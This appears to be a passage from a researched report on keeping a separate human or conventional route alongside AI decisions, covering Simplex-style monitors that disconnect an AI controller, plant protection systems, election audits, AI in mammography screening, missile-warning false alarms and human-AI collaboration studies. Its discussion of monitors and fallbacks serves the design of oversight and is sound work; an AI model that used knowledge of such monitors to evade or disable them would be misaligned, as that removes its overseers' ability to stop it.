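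Hiding the AI's answer may not be enough if reviewers can infer it from which cases they receive. If the software in the Medicare pilot approves clear requests automatically, a clinician who receives a file can tell that the software did not approve it, even if she cannot see the recommendation. The company could prevent this by mixing in files that the software would have approved. Clinicians would then have to read more files, but they would also find wrong approvals.

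A person who decides without seeing the AI's recommendation can still be misled by errors in the file if both work from the same one. If a fax is missing the page that records a patient's physiotherapy, both may refuse the request. A clinician could find the missing page by calling the doctor's office, but this takes longer. Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar weakness in automatic guards, which share the AI's errors if they rely on the same model of their surroundings.

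An organisation can use the separate route for all cases, a random sample or only the most serious ones. Using it for all cases makes it possible to correct any individual error. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the AI is wrong, including in cases that look routine, but corrects very few of its errors. Using the route only for serious cases protects the people with the most to lose, but gives little information about how the AI performs on the others.

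When the routes disagree, the organisation can ask another person, take the safer action or wait. Suppose that half of the 1,000 cases are requests that deserve approval, that errors are spread evenly, and that the organisation approves whenever the routes disagree. Wrong refusals fall from the AI's 20 to 2, because a request is now refused only if both routes refuse it. But wrong approvals rise from 20 to 68. This rule is better than using the AI alone only if a wrong refusal is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a wrong approval.

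Waiting gives the organisation time to collect more evidence, but a patient whose request is on hold goes without treatment, just as she would after a refusal. An organisation that chooses to wait therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes.

A fallback also needs a trigger, such as the confidence threshold in Microsoft's design pattern. According to the pattern, the handover can fail because it comes too late, people don't notice it, or they don't know how to take over. A confidence threshold also misses errors that the AI makes with high confidence. The rate of disputes can reveal these errors if the separate route keeps running on at least a sample of cases. If the AI's error rate in the example rose from 4 to 20 per cent, the share of disputed cases would double from 13 to 26 per cent.

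The organisation must also decide who or what can trigger the switch. An automatic monitor is fast and isn't subject to social pressure, but it detects only the problems its designers anticipated. A clinician may notice a new problem, such as a run of odd refusals after a software update. But the clinician's warning may achieve little if only a manager with a backlog to clear can suspend the software. Microsoft also raises the possibility of letting users switch to the fallback themselves, especially when the stakes are high.

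### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers who build aircraft and robots often make the switch automatic. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit alarm sounded and his instructor radioed him three times, but he could not respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

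The complex controller in this case was a human, but the same safeguard can be used with an AI. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe one version, the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple controller that can stop or stabilise the machine, and a monitor that chooses between them. The AI is normally in control while the monitor keeps checking the machine's state. If the monitor finds danger, it disconnects the AI and uses the simple controller's commands instead.

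The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still rescue the machine. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish between states that break no safety rule now and states from which the controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it is too late to brake. If braking slows the car by *b* metres per second every second, a car travelling at speed *v* can stop only when

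distance to the wall > v² / (2 × b)

With strong brakes (*b* = 8), a car at 100 miles an hour needs about 125 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. An engineer can check this rule without knowing how the AI chooses its speed. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because proving that the guard works gets no harder as the AI becomes more complex, and the proof still holds when a developer replaces the AI.

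Returning control to the AI can be risky too. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version can return control to the AI. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the machine is safe and stable. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. One remedy is to require a wider safety margin for switching back to the AI than for staying with it.

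The guard must also keep working when the AI fails. Nesti and colleagues ran both on one chip but isolated them from each other, and gave the safe side control of the sensors and motors. The simple controller would then keep working through a crash, a cyberattack or a late answer on the AI's side. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, but it is a research agenda and does not test the proposal.

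These guards have drawbacks even when they work. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the guards can raise false alarms and intervene crudely, for example by stopping a machine that was in no danger. They cite the graduated approach in nuclear plants, where a layer between normal control and full shutdown limits the reactor.

The pattern is harder to apply to office decisions. A braking rule works because engineers can define a collision and know that a stationary car is usually safe. No formula determines whether a patient needs a nerve stimulator, and neither refusing nor approving the request is always safe. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and check for many tasks people now give to language models. A simple rule can still block some errors, such as a refusal for missing physiotherapy records when the file contains them. To catch other errors, the separate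 route has to be a person or another AI, and neither has the guarantees of a verified controller.

### The cost in staff and delay

In displacement, people make one judgment for each case and another for each dispute. In the four medical studies, people and the AI agreed on 61 to 74 per cent of cases, so displacement would need about 1.3 to 1.4 judgments per case. The decide-first procedure needs two, although the second is often quick. An ordinary review needs one, which may take only seconds if the reviewer trusts the AI.

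At ten minutes a file, the 1,132 judgments in the example would take about 189 hours. Disputed cases would also take longer to decide, since a second person has to find time for them. Some decisions must be made too quickly for people to make them. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend full automation for balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, with safeguards built into the design.

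Supporters of separate routes reply that most organisations don't need to use them for every case. For critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen propose adjusting human involvement to the stakes. People would supervise routine operation, approve high-consequence actions such as restoring a failed service, and set the goals and limits in a crisis. But a person who approves an action the AI has proposed is only reviewing it, unless the organisation first asks her what she would do.

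Suppose the organisation uses a separate route for the 100 most serious of its 1,000 cases and for a random 5 per cent of the others. This would take about 164 judgments, including the disputes, or 27 hours. Wrong decisions among the serious cases would fall from about 4 with the AI alone to fewer than 2. If those cases account for half the harm that the AI's errors cause, the organisation gets about half the benefit of full coverage for roughly a seventh of the work. But the few people it employs for this could not handle all 1,000 cases if the AI failed.

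The saving also depends on identifying the serious cases without relying on the AI. In the Medicare pilot, the company could sort requests by the treatment and the likely harm of going without it, instead of by the software's confidence. The random sample would then show whether serious cases were ending up in the wrong group. The AI would be wrong in only about two of the 45 sampled files, so the company would need many months of results to estimate the error rate with any precision.

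## Separate routes in use: industrial plants, elections, cancer screening and missile warning

Long before they had to consider AI, engineers, election officials and military planners built separate routes to protect against broken equipment, faulty software and human mistakes. Some of these routes have a record of several decades. Breast screening programmes have long had two people examine the same images, and some have recently replaced one of them with AI.

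| Setting | Usual route | Separate route | When the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and nuclear plants | Control software and operators | Protection system with a fixed limit, plus manual controls | The protection system stops the process |
| Elections | Scanners and counting software | Officials who read a random sample of paper ballots | The sample grows, if necessary into a full hand count |
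| Breast screening | One radiologist | Another radiologist, or an AI | A consensus meeting decides |
| Missile warning | Satellites that detect launches | Radars that detect missiles in flight | Officers look for a fault while time runs out |

The differences in the last column largely explain why some of these arrangements work better than others. Operators can usually stop a plant safely and election officials can look at a ballot again, but a radiologist or a warning officer has no such simple way to settle a dispute.

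### Industrial and nuclear plants

In a chemical plant, control software might keep the pressure in a vessel steady by adjusting valves. A separate protection system has its own pressure sensor, simple logic and shut-off valve. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, the protection system stops the process, whatever the control software is doing. Replacing the control software with an AI would not weaken this protection, as long as the AI could not change the limit or block the shut-off valve.

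When the two routes conflict, the protection system always takes precedence, so nobody has to work out which is right. The plant loses some production when there is a false alarm, which gives operators a reason to bypass a system that trips too often.

Protection systems rarely have to act, so a broken one can go unnoticed for a long time. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but staff had not fitted the padlock that held the switch in its working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. Network connections can also make a protection system less separate from the rest of the plant. In 2017, attackers who had broken into a Saudi petrochemical plant's network also reached its safety controllers, and the plant shut down when their code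 caused a fault.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, is particularly concerned about common-cause failure in digital equipment, because a reactor's redundant protection channels may all run the same software. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for staff who review such equipment, says that most digital systems are too complex to test fully.

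Under that guide, a company must show that it can prevent or mitigate a shared failure, or that the failure would not add significant risk. Otherwise, it must provide a diverse backup, meaning one that the same flaw is unlikely to disable. The backup can be automatic, or manual if operators have enough time to act. The control room must also have displays and manual controls, independent of the digital system, for critical functions such as stopping the nuclear reaction and cooling the core. Operators need the separate displays because they may not know that they need to act if they see only the failed system's readings. The guide is not binding, and companies can propose another approach that is equally safe.

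An incident at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey shows both the value of a manual route and a weakness in how people use it. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the reactor was starting up at 20 per cent power on February 22, 1983, when low water in a steam generator triggered an automatic trip signal. The signal should have opened two trip breakers, cutting the power that holds up the control rods so that they drop into the core and stop the reaction. Neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, operators successfully tripped the reactor by hand.

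Having two breakers did not help because, as the NRC later found, both had worn out through improper maintenance. The manual command worked because it also powered a second release coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The manual route therefore relied on the same breakers as the automatic one, but not on the part that had failed.

The successful manual trip also hid the failure. Investigators concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor and did not realise that the breakers had failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* says that control room indications and computer data showed the failure. The operators restarted the plant, and the same thing happened three days later. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then. An organisation that uses a fallback therefore needs to record which route produced each result.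 If it records only that the result was acceptable, it may keep running a primary system that no longer works.

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, now also require every pressurised water reactor to have backup equipment that starts emergency cooling water and stops the turbine if the reactor fails to trip. This equipment must differ from the trip system from the sensor's output to the final device. Because the requirement doesn't cover the sensor itself, the two systems can still share one, and a false reading could affect both.

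Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of many of its rules in July 2026 and aims to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The proposal would make it easier for companies to depart from the general design criteria, which include separating protection from control. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards notes in its letter on the proposal, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), that companies would still have to provide several layers of defence. But it doubts the draft guidance's claim that following the existing licensing rules is enough to guarantee those layers in new types of reactor.

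AI makes a plant's level of protection harder to calculate. According to FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use*, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators found that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. They recommend limiting the component's inputs and outputs with conventional systems and surrounding it with "diverse, redundant and isolated systems". A company could then base its safety case on equipment whose failure rate it can estimate.

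CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, have issued joint guidance with partners from five other countries. It covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as dams and wastewater plants. The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set thresholds for reverting, such as when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

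The guidance also recommends that operators plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI, and negotiate the ability to disable AI features in equipment they buy. It warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. To keep those skills and check the AI, staff should learn to use other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. Reverting to an older automatic controller relies less on manual skills, but someone still has to maintain and test it.

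All of this is voluntary, and the agencies leave each operator to set the thresholds, which can be difficult. In one of the guidance's invented examples, an AI is supposed to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If it wrongly reports that a generator is healthy, its performance will look fine until the generator breaks down. A threshold can trigger the fallback in time only if the operator has another way to measure the generator's condition.

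### Elections

In most US elections, scanners read paper ballots and software adds up the votes. People can also count the same ballots by hand, which gives officials a separate route to the result. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US standards agency NIST, called this principle "software independence" in 2006. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot change who wins without leaving evidence that people could find. In a stronger version, officials can also correct the result without rerunning the election.

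Software independence makes an error detectable, but someone still has to look for it. Officials can use a risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark developed in the late 2000s, to determine how many ballots to examine. They first choose a risk limit, the largest acceptable chance that the audit will confirm the wrong winner.

Suppose that scanners report 55,000 votes for candidate A and 45,000 for candidate B, and that the risk limit is 5 per cent. Officials draw ballots at random, each time from the full pile, and keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 for each ballot for A and by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for each ballot for B. After *a* ballots for A and *b* for B,

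score = 1.1ᵃ × 0.9ᵇ

The audit ends when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. If the first 600 ballots include 330 for A and 270 for B, the score is about 20.2, and the officials confirm A's victory. If the 600 ballots split evenly, the score is about 0.05, so the officials keep drawing. If the score never reaches 20, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count replaces the scanners' result.

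The 5 per cent limit follows from the multipliers. If A did not win, at most half the ballots are for A, so each draw multiplies the score on average by no more than 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the software works or why it failed.

The number of ballots officials need to check depends mainly on the margin. With the same risk limit and an accurate machine count, they would need to check about 150 ballots on average if the result was 60 to 40, 600 if it was 55 to 45, and 15,000 if it was 51 to 49. The audit therefore needs few ballots except in close races, where a small error could change the winner. A small sample can be enough only because the audit protects a single overall result. It would not be enough in the Medicare pilot, where every wrong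 refusal needs its own correction.

An audit also requires that officials store the paper ballots securely and that the marks on them show what the voters wanted. Voters who fill in a ballot by hand make that record before any software reads it. In some places, voters choose on a touchscreen and a machine prints the ballot, so the paper is an independent record only if they check it. In 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether voters do this in a mock election with 241 people, using machines that changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40 per cent of the voters looked over their ballots, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. A later hand count would not have revealed the unreported changes, because the paper itself recorded the wrong choices.

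Paper ballots have exposed mistakes in election results. In Antrim County, Michigan, early results in 2020 wrongly put Joe Biden about 3,000 votes ahead because officials had changed some ballots without updating all the scanners. A corrected count put Donald Trump about 3,800 ahead, and a hand count changed that margin by only 12 votes. In Georgia, the presidential race was so close that officials audited it by counting all of the roughly 5 million ballots by hand. The audit confirmed that Biden had won and uncovered several thousand ballots that a few counties had left out of their totals.

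### Breast cancer screening

A radiologist in a screening programme may read hundreds of images a week, almost all of them normal, and can easily overlook a small tumour. Many programmes, including Germany's, therefore have two radiologists read each examination independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. If they disagree, a consensus meeting can decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* suggests that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

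Double reading does not always provide a separate route. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. She may still notice something the first radiologist missed, but she is closer to a reviewer than an independent reader.

From the late 1990s, US clinics used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, to try to get some of the benefit of a second reader. Its designers intended radiologists to read the images alone before looking at the marks, but the same person made both judgments. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 US mammograms read with or without the software and found no gain in accuracy. In a British trial published in 2008, however, one reader using the software found about as many cancers as two readers without it.

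The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a newer AI system, Transpara. As far as Lång and colleagues knew, MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. It assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth.

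The radiologists in the AI group saw the score for every examination. For scores from 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, after first reading the images without the marks. The researchers told them to recall women in the highest-scoring 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Any second reader could also see the first reader's assessment.

MASAI therefore did not test a separate route. The radiologists looked at the images before the AI's marks appeared, which gave them some independence in judging *where* a cancer might be, but they already knew the AI's score for how suspicious the examination was. In a passage quoted by Imaging Technology News (2025), the researchers say they wanted "to introduce a beneficial bias" by making the radiologists aware of how common cancer was among examinations with similar scores.

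The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* and a workload calculation from Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women.

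| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per woman | 1.16 | 2.08 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' requirement to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, but does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

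It is less clear how much the women gained from the additional detections. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Combined with the sensitivity figures, these counts imply that AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the others may have been slow-growing cancers that doctors would otherwise have found later, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

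MASAI is good evidence that well-designed assistance can improve human review. It also challenges the case for separate routes, because two radiologists without AI found fewer cancers than a system that usually used one radiologist with AI. But these averages don't isolate the cases where the AI gave a low score to an image with a visible cancer. Only one radiologist read each of those images, already knowing the score, and the trial did not test whether radiologists would have spotted those cancers without it.

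A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), kept the routes separate. Two radiologists read each of 15,356 examinations without seeing the results from Transpara, the AI software. A case went to the consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious or Transpara gave it a score of 10.

The radiologists found 105 cancers and Transpara found 102. Together they found 115, including ten that only Transpara found and 13 that only the radiologists found. The nine invasive cancers that only Transpara found were all of a relatively slow-growing type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. These numbers are too small to establish a lasting difference in the types of cancer each route misses.

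Finding the ten additional cancers increased the number of cases sent to the consensus conference from 1,403 to 2,264, or 86 more for each additional cancer. Recalls rose from 689 to 838, so for each additional cancer found, about 14 more women had further tests that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists could also see the AI's results during the conference, so they may have deferred to it when settling disagreements. The study counted only cancers that screening found, so it cannot show how many both routes missed.

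Replacing one of two radiologists with AI could keep two separate routes with less human work. Lehnen and colleagues calculate that this would have found about 110 of the 115 cancers, against 105 for two radiologists, although the difference was not statistically significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a similar result from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the radiologists also read without seeing the AI's results. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). A programme that already pays for two radiologists can therefore keep a separate human route without hiring more people, by hiding the AI's results from the radiologist who remains.

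### Missile warning

The US early-warning system looks for nuclear attacks with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground-based radars later detect the missile itself. The military calls this dual phenomenology because the two rely on different physical effects, so sunlight that triggers a false alarm from a heat sensor should not also produce a false missile on radar.

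If satellites alone report an attack, officers can wait for the radars, but this uses up much of the time available for a decision. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Unlike a plant's protection system, a warning centre has no action that is safe in every case.

Three false missile warnings show how separate checks have worked in practice. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack because test data had got into the live warning computer. Fighters took off, but officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip in a communications device made displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers found that the sensors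 showed no attack. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

In both cases, the error arose in equipment that handled the sensors' data, so two kinds of sensor would not have helped an officer who looked only at the final display. The officers avoided the mistake because they could contact the sensor sites directly. The United States later moved testing to a separate facility and added checks for corrupted messages.

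On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. No missiles arrived, and investigators later attributed the false reports to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

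Petrov's judgment was a separate route because his idea of what an attack would look like did not come from the satellites. But he could not be sure he was right, and another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. Three alarms that ended safely are also far too few to estimate how often people would catch a false alarm.

AI could weaken this separation without being part of the launch controls. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that leaders also rely on intelligence reports, conventional sensors and planning tools. AI in any of these could influence a nuclear decision without the leaders knowing. Suppose a model wrongly reports that an enemy is moving its mobile launchers, and an hour later software using the same model flags a possible launch. An officer in Petrov's position might treat the report and the alarm as two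 independent signs of an attack, although both came from the same error. She might even have learned from that model what a real attack should look like.

Experts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command systems. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), say that China, Russia and the United States are installing AI for analysis and decision support in conventional and nuclear command systems. Part of the disagreement may be about where the nuclear system ends. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, according to Shanahan, and many conventional networks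 feed into them.

Klare and Liang also doubt that developers can train AI well for early warning. Hardly any real data on nuclear attacks exist, so a model would have to learn from simulations. It might pick up patterns that exist only in the simulations and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

Governments have mostly responded with pledges of human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up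 decisions but keep it subordinate to human authority.

These pledges rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but they do not guarantee a separate route. A president who reads an AI-generated assessment and then gives the order keeps a human in the loop but may have no evidence that didn't pass through the AI. The American promise could support a stricter standard because it covers "informing" decisions as well as carrying them out. However, Klare and Liang object that the policy gives little detail on how to apply it.

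The Arms Control Association proposes that nuclear powers keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise the use of weapons, with a person carrying information from one to the other. This "firebreak" would stop a false alarm from triggering a launch automatically, but it would not help the person recognise the alarm as false. To do that, she would need the original sensor data or another source that the AI had not processed.

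Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study how AI in other systems could affect nuclear decisions. That would help leaders tell whether two reports are independent. He wants the studies to begin now, because in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

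## The view that a human route can make decisions worse

In experiments on ordinary tasks, people who can overrule an AI that is better than they are tend to make the final decisions less accurate. Supporters of full automation argue that an organisation with such an AI should let it decide alone. They add that human review takes time and can reassure the public about a system nobody has really checked. Governments that promise to keep a human in nuclear decisions assume instead that a person makes those decisions safer.

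### The trouble with checking a better decision-maker

A reviewer helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI made 40 errors and the reviewer accepted 70 per cent of them, so she corrected 12. If a new version of the AI makes only 10 errors and she accepts the same share, she corrects 3. She then does net harm if she overturns more than 3 of the AI's 990 right answers, which could happen during a brief lapse in attention.

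As the AI improves, a disagreement is also less likely to mean that the AI is wrong. Let *a* be the AI's error rate and *h* the person's. If they err independently,

share of disputes in which the AI is right = h × (1 − a) / (h × (1 − a) + a × (1 − h))

If the person is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the AI is right in 73 per cent of disputes when its own error rate is 4 per cent, and in 92 per cent when it is 1 per cent. Unless something in the file shows her which disputes the AI got wrong, she should defer to it every time, and the organisation gains nothing by asking her. Reading the 1,000 files at ten minutes each also takes her about 167 hours, while patients wait for their answers.

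In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro argues for automation in war, where it is most controversial. He imagines soldiers who know only that a white van may be carrying explosives. Defenders of human control say that a person on the spot can read cues no system could capture, such as how the van moves. Santoro replies that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a model can use them too, and that if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

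Santoro wants commanders to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and to build that balance into the system. Operators would monitor the system as a whole for signs of failure rather than overrule single decisions. He thinks a last-minute override cannot reliably make up for bad design. If he is right, an army that counts on the override may test the system less thoroughly than it should.

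His argument about the van leaves out the possibility that the soldier knows something the system's sensors never recorded. Researchers can test whether people have such information and whether they can use it well alongside the AI's answer.

### Two large reviews of experiments

The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026) updates it with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which overlap with the earlier set. Both use Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive value means that people working with AI did better than the comparison.

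| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but an organisation would have done better by using either people or AI alone, whichever performed better. Both losses in the bottom row are statistically significant.

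In the 2024 analysis, adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better at the task (*g* = −0.54), but when people were better, the combination outperformed either alone (*g* = +0.46). In one of the studies, an AI was 73 per cent accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate and people with the AI were 69 per cent accurate, 4 points below the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

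A hospital can't simply copy the comparison in the table's bottom row, because the researchers picked the better performer after seeing the results, and a hospital has to choose beforehand. The trend over time is also unclear. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was fading. The 2026 update found a loss again, but only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the selection and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

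The 2024 analysis is mainly evidence about review steps, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The few experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance had better results on average, but the gain was not significant. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was also associated with better performance.

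### Radiologists with and without an AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested both questions that Santoro's example raises. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of how likely each medical condition was, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. This gave four setups: the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimate, with the history, and with both.

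Most of the radiologists (159) assessed 60 patients each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient, so the researchers could see how the AI changed an individual judgment. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

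The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. It also slowed the radiologists by about 4 per cent. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they could not combine it well with the AI's estimates.

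The average includes gains and losses that cancel out. Seeing the AI's estimate made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, when both should have been 1. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

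These mistakes can occur together. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a certain condition, and that a radiologist sees a faint shadow and judges it harmless. From the same shadow, the AI estimates a 30 per cent probability of the condition. She raises her own estimate because 30 per cent is well above the usual rate, although the AI's estimate reflects nothing about the shadow that she had not already considered. She may give the AI too little weight in general and still adjust her estimate in the wrong direction here.

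Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, taking into account errors and the cost of a radiologist's time. For the condition they examined most closely, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a missed diagnosis is very costly, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers conclude that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI".

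This supports automating part of the work but not all of it, since people did better than the AI when it was uncertain. A newer system could shift the balance, because the AI in the experiment was an image classifier first described in 2019, and a current model could read the clinical history as well. Radiologists may also change with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. They may have learned when to trust it, or become more willing to agree with it. Mortality did not change, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right.

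In a related experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people online to judge whether statements were true. The best arrangement let the AI (GPT-4o) judge the statements it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Showing those people the AI's estimate made almost no difference, but it improved people's accuracy significantly when they had to decide every case.

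The researchers also calculated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. For this task, two years of progress in AI removed nearly all the benefit of involving people.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Researchers based mainly at MIT have developed a mathematical model of this kind of mistake (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). They published the first version of their paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, in February. Their example is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only the doctor's finding is available, a patient the doctor flags has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease. If the AI also flags the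 patient and its evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83 per cent.

If the AI had relied on exactly the same test results as the doctor, its agreement would add no information, and the chance would still be 6.5 per cent. A doctor who overlooked this would be far too confident. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

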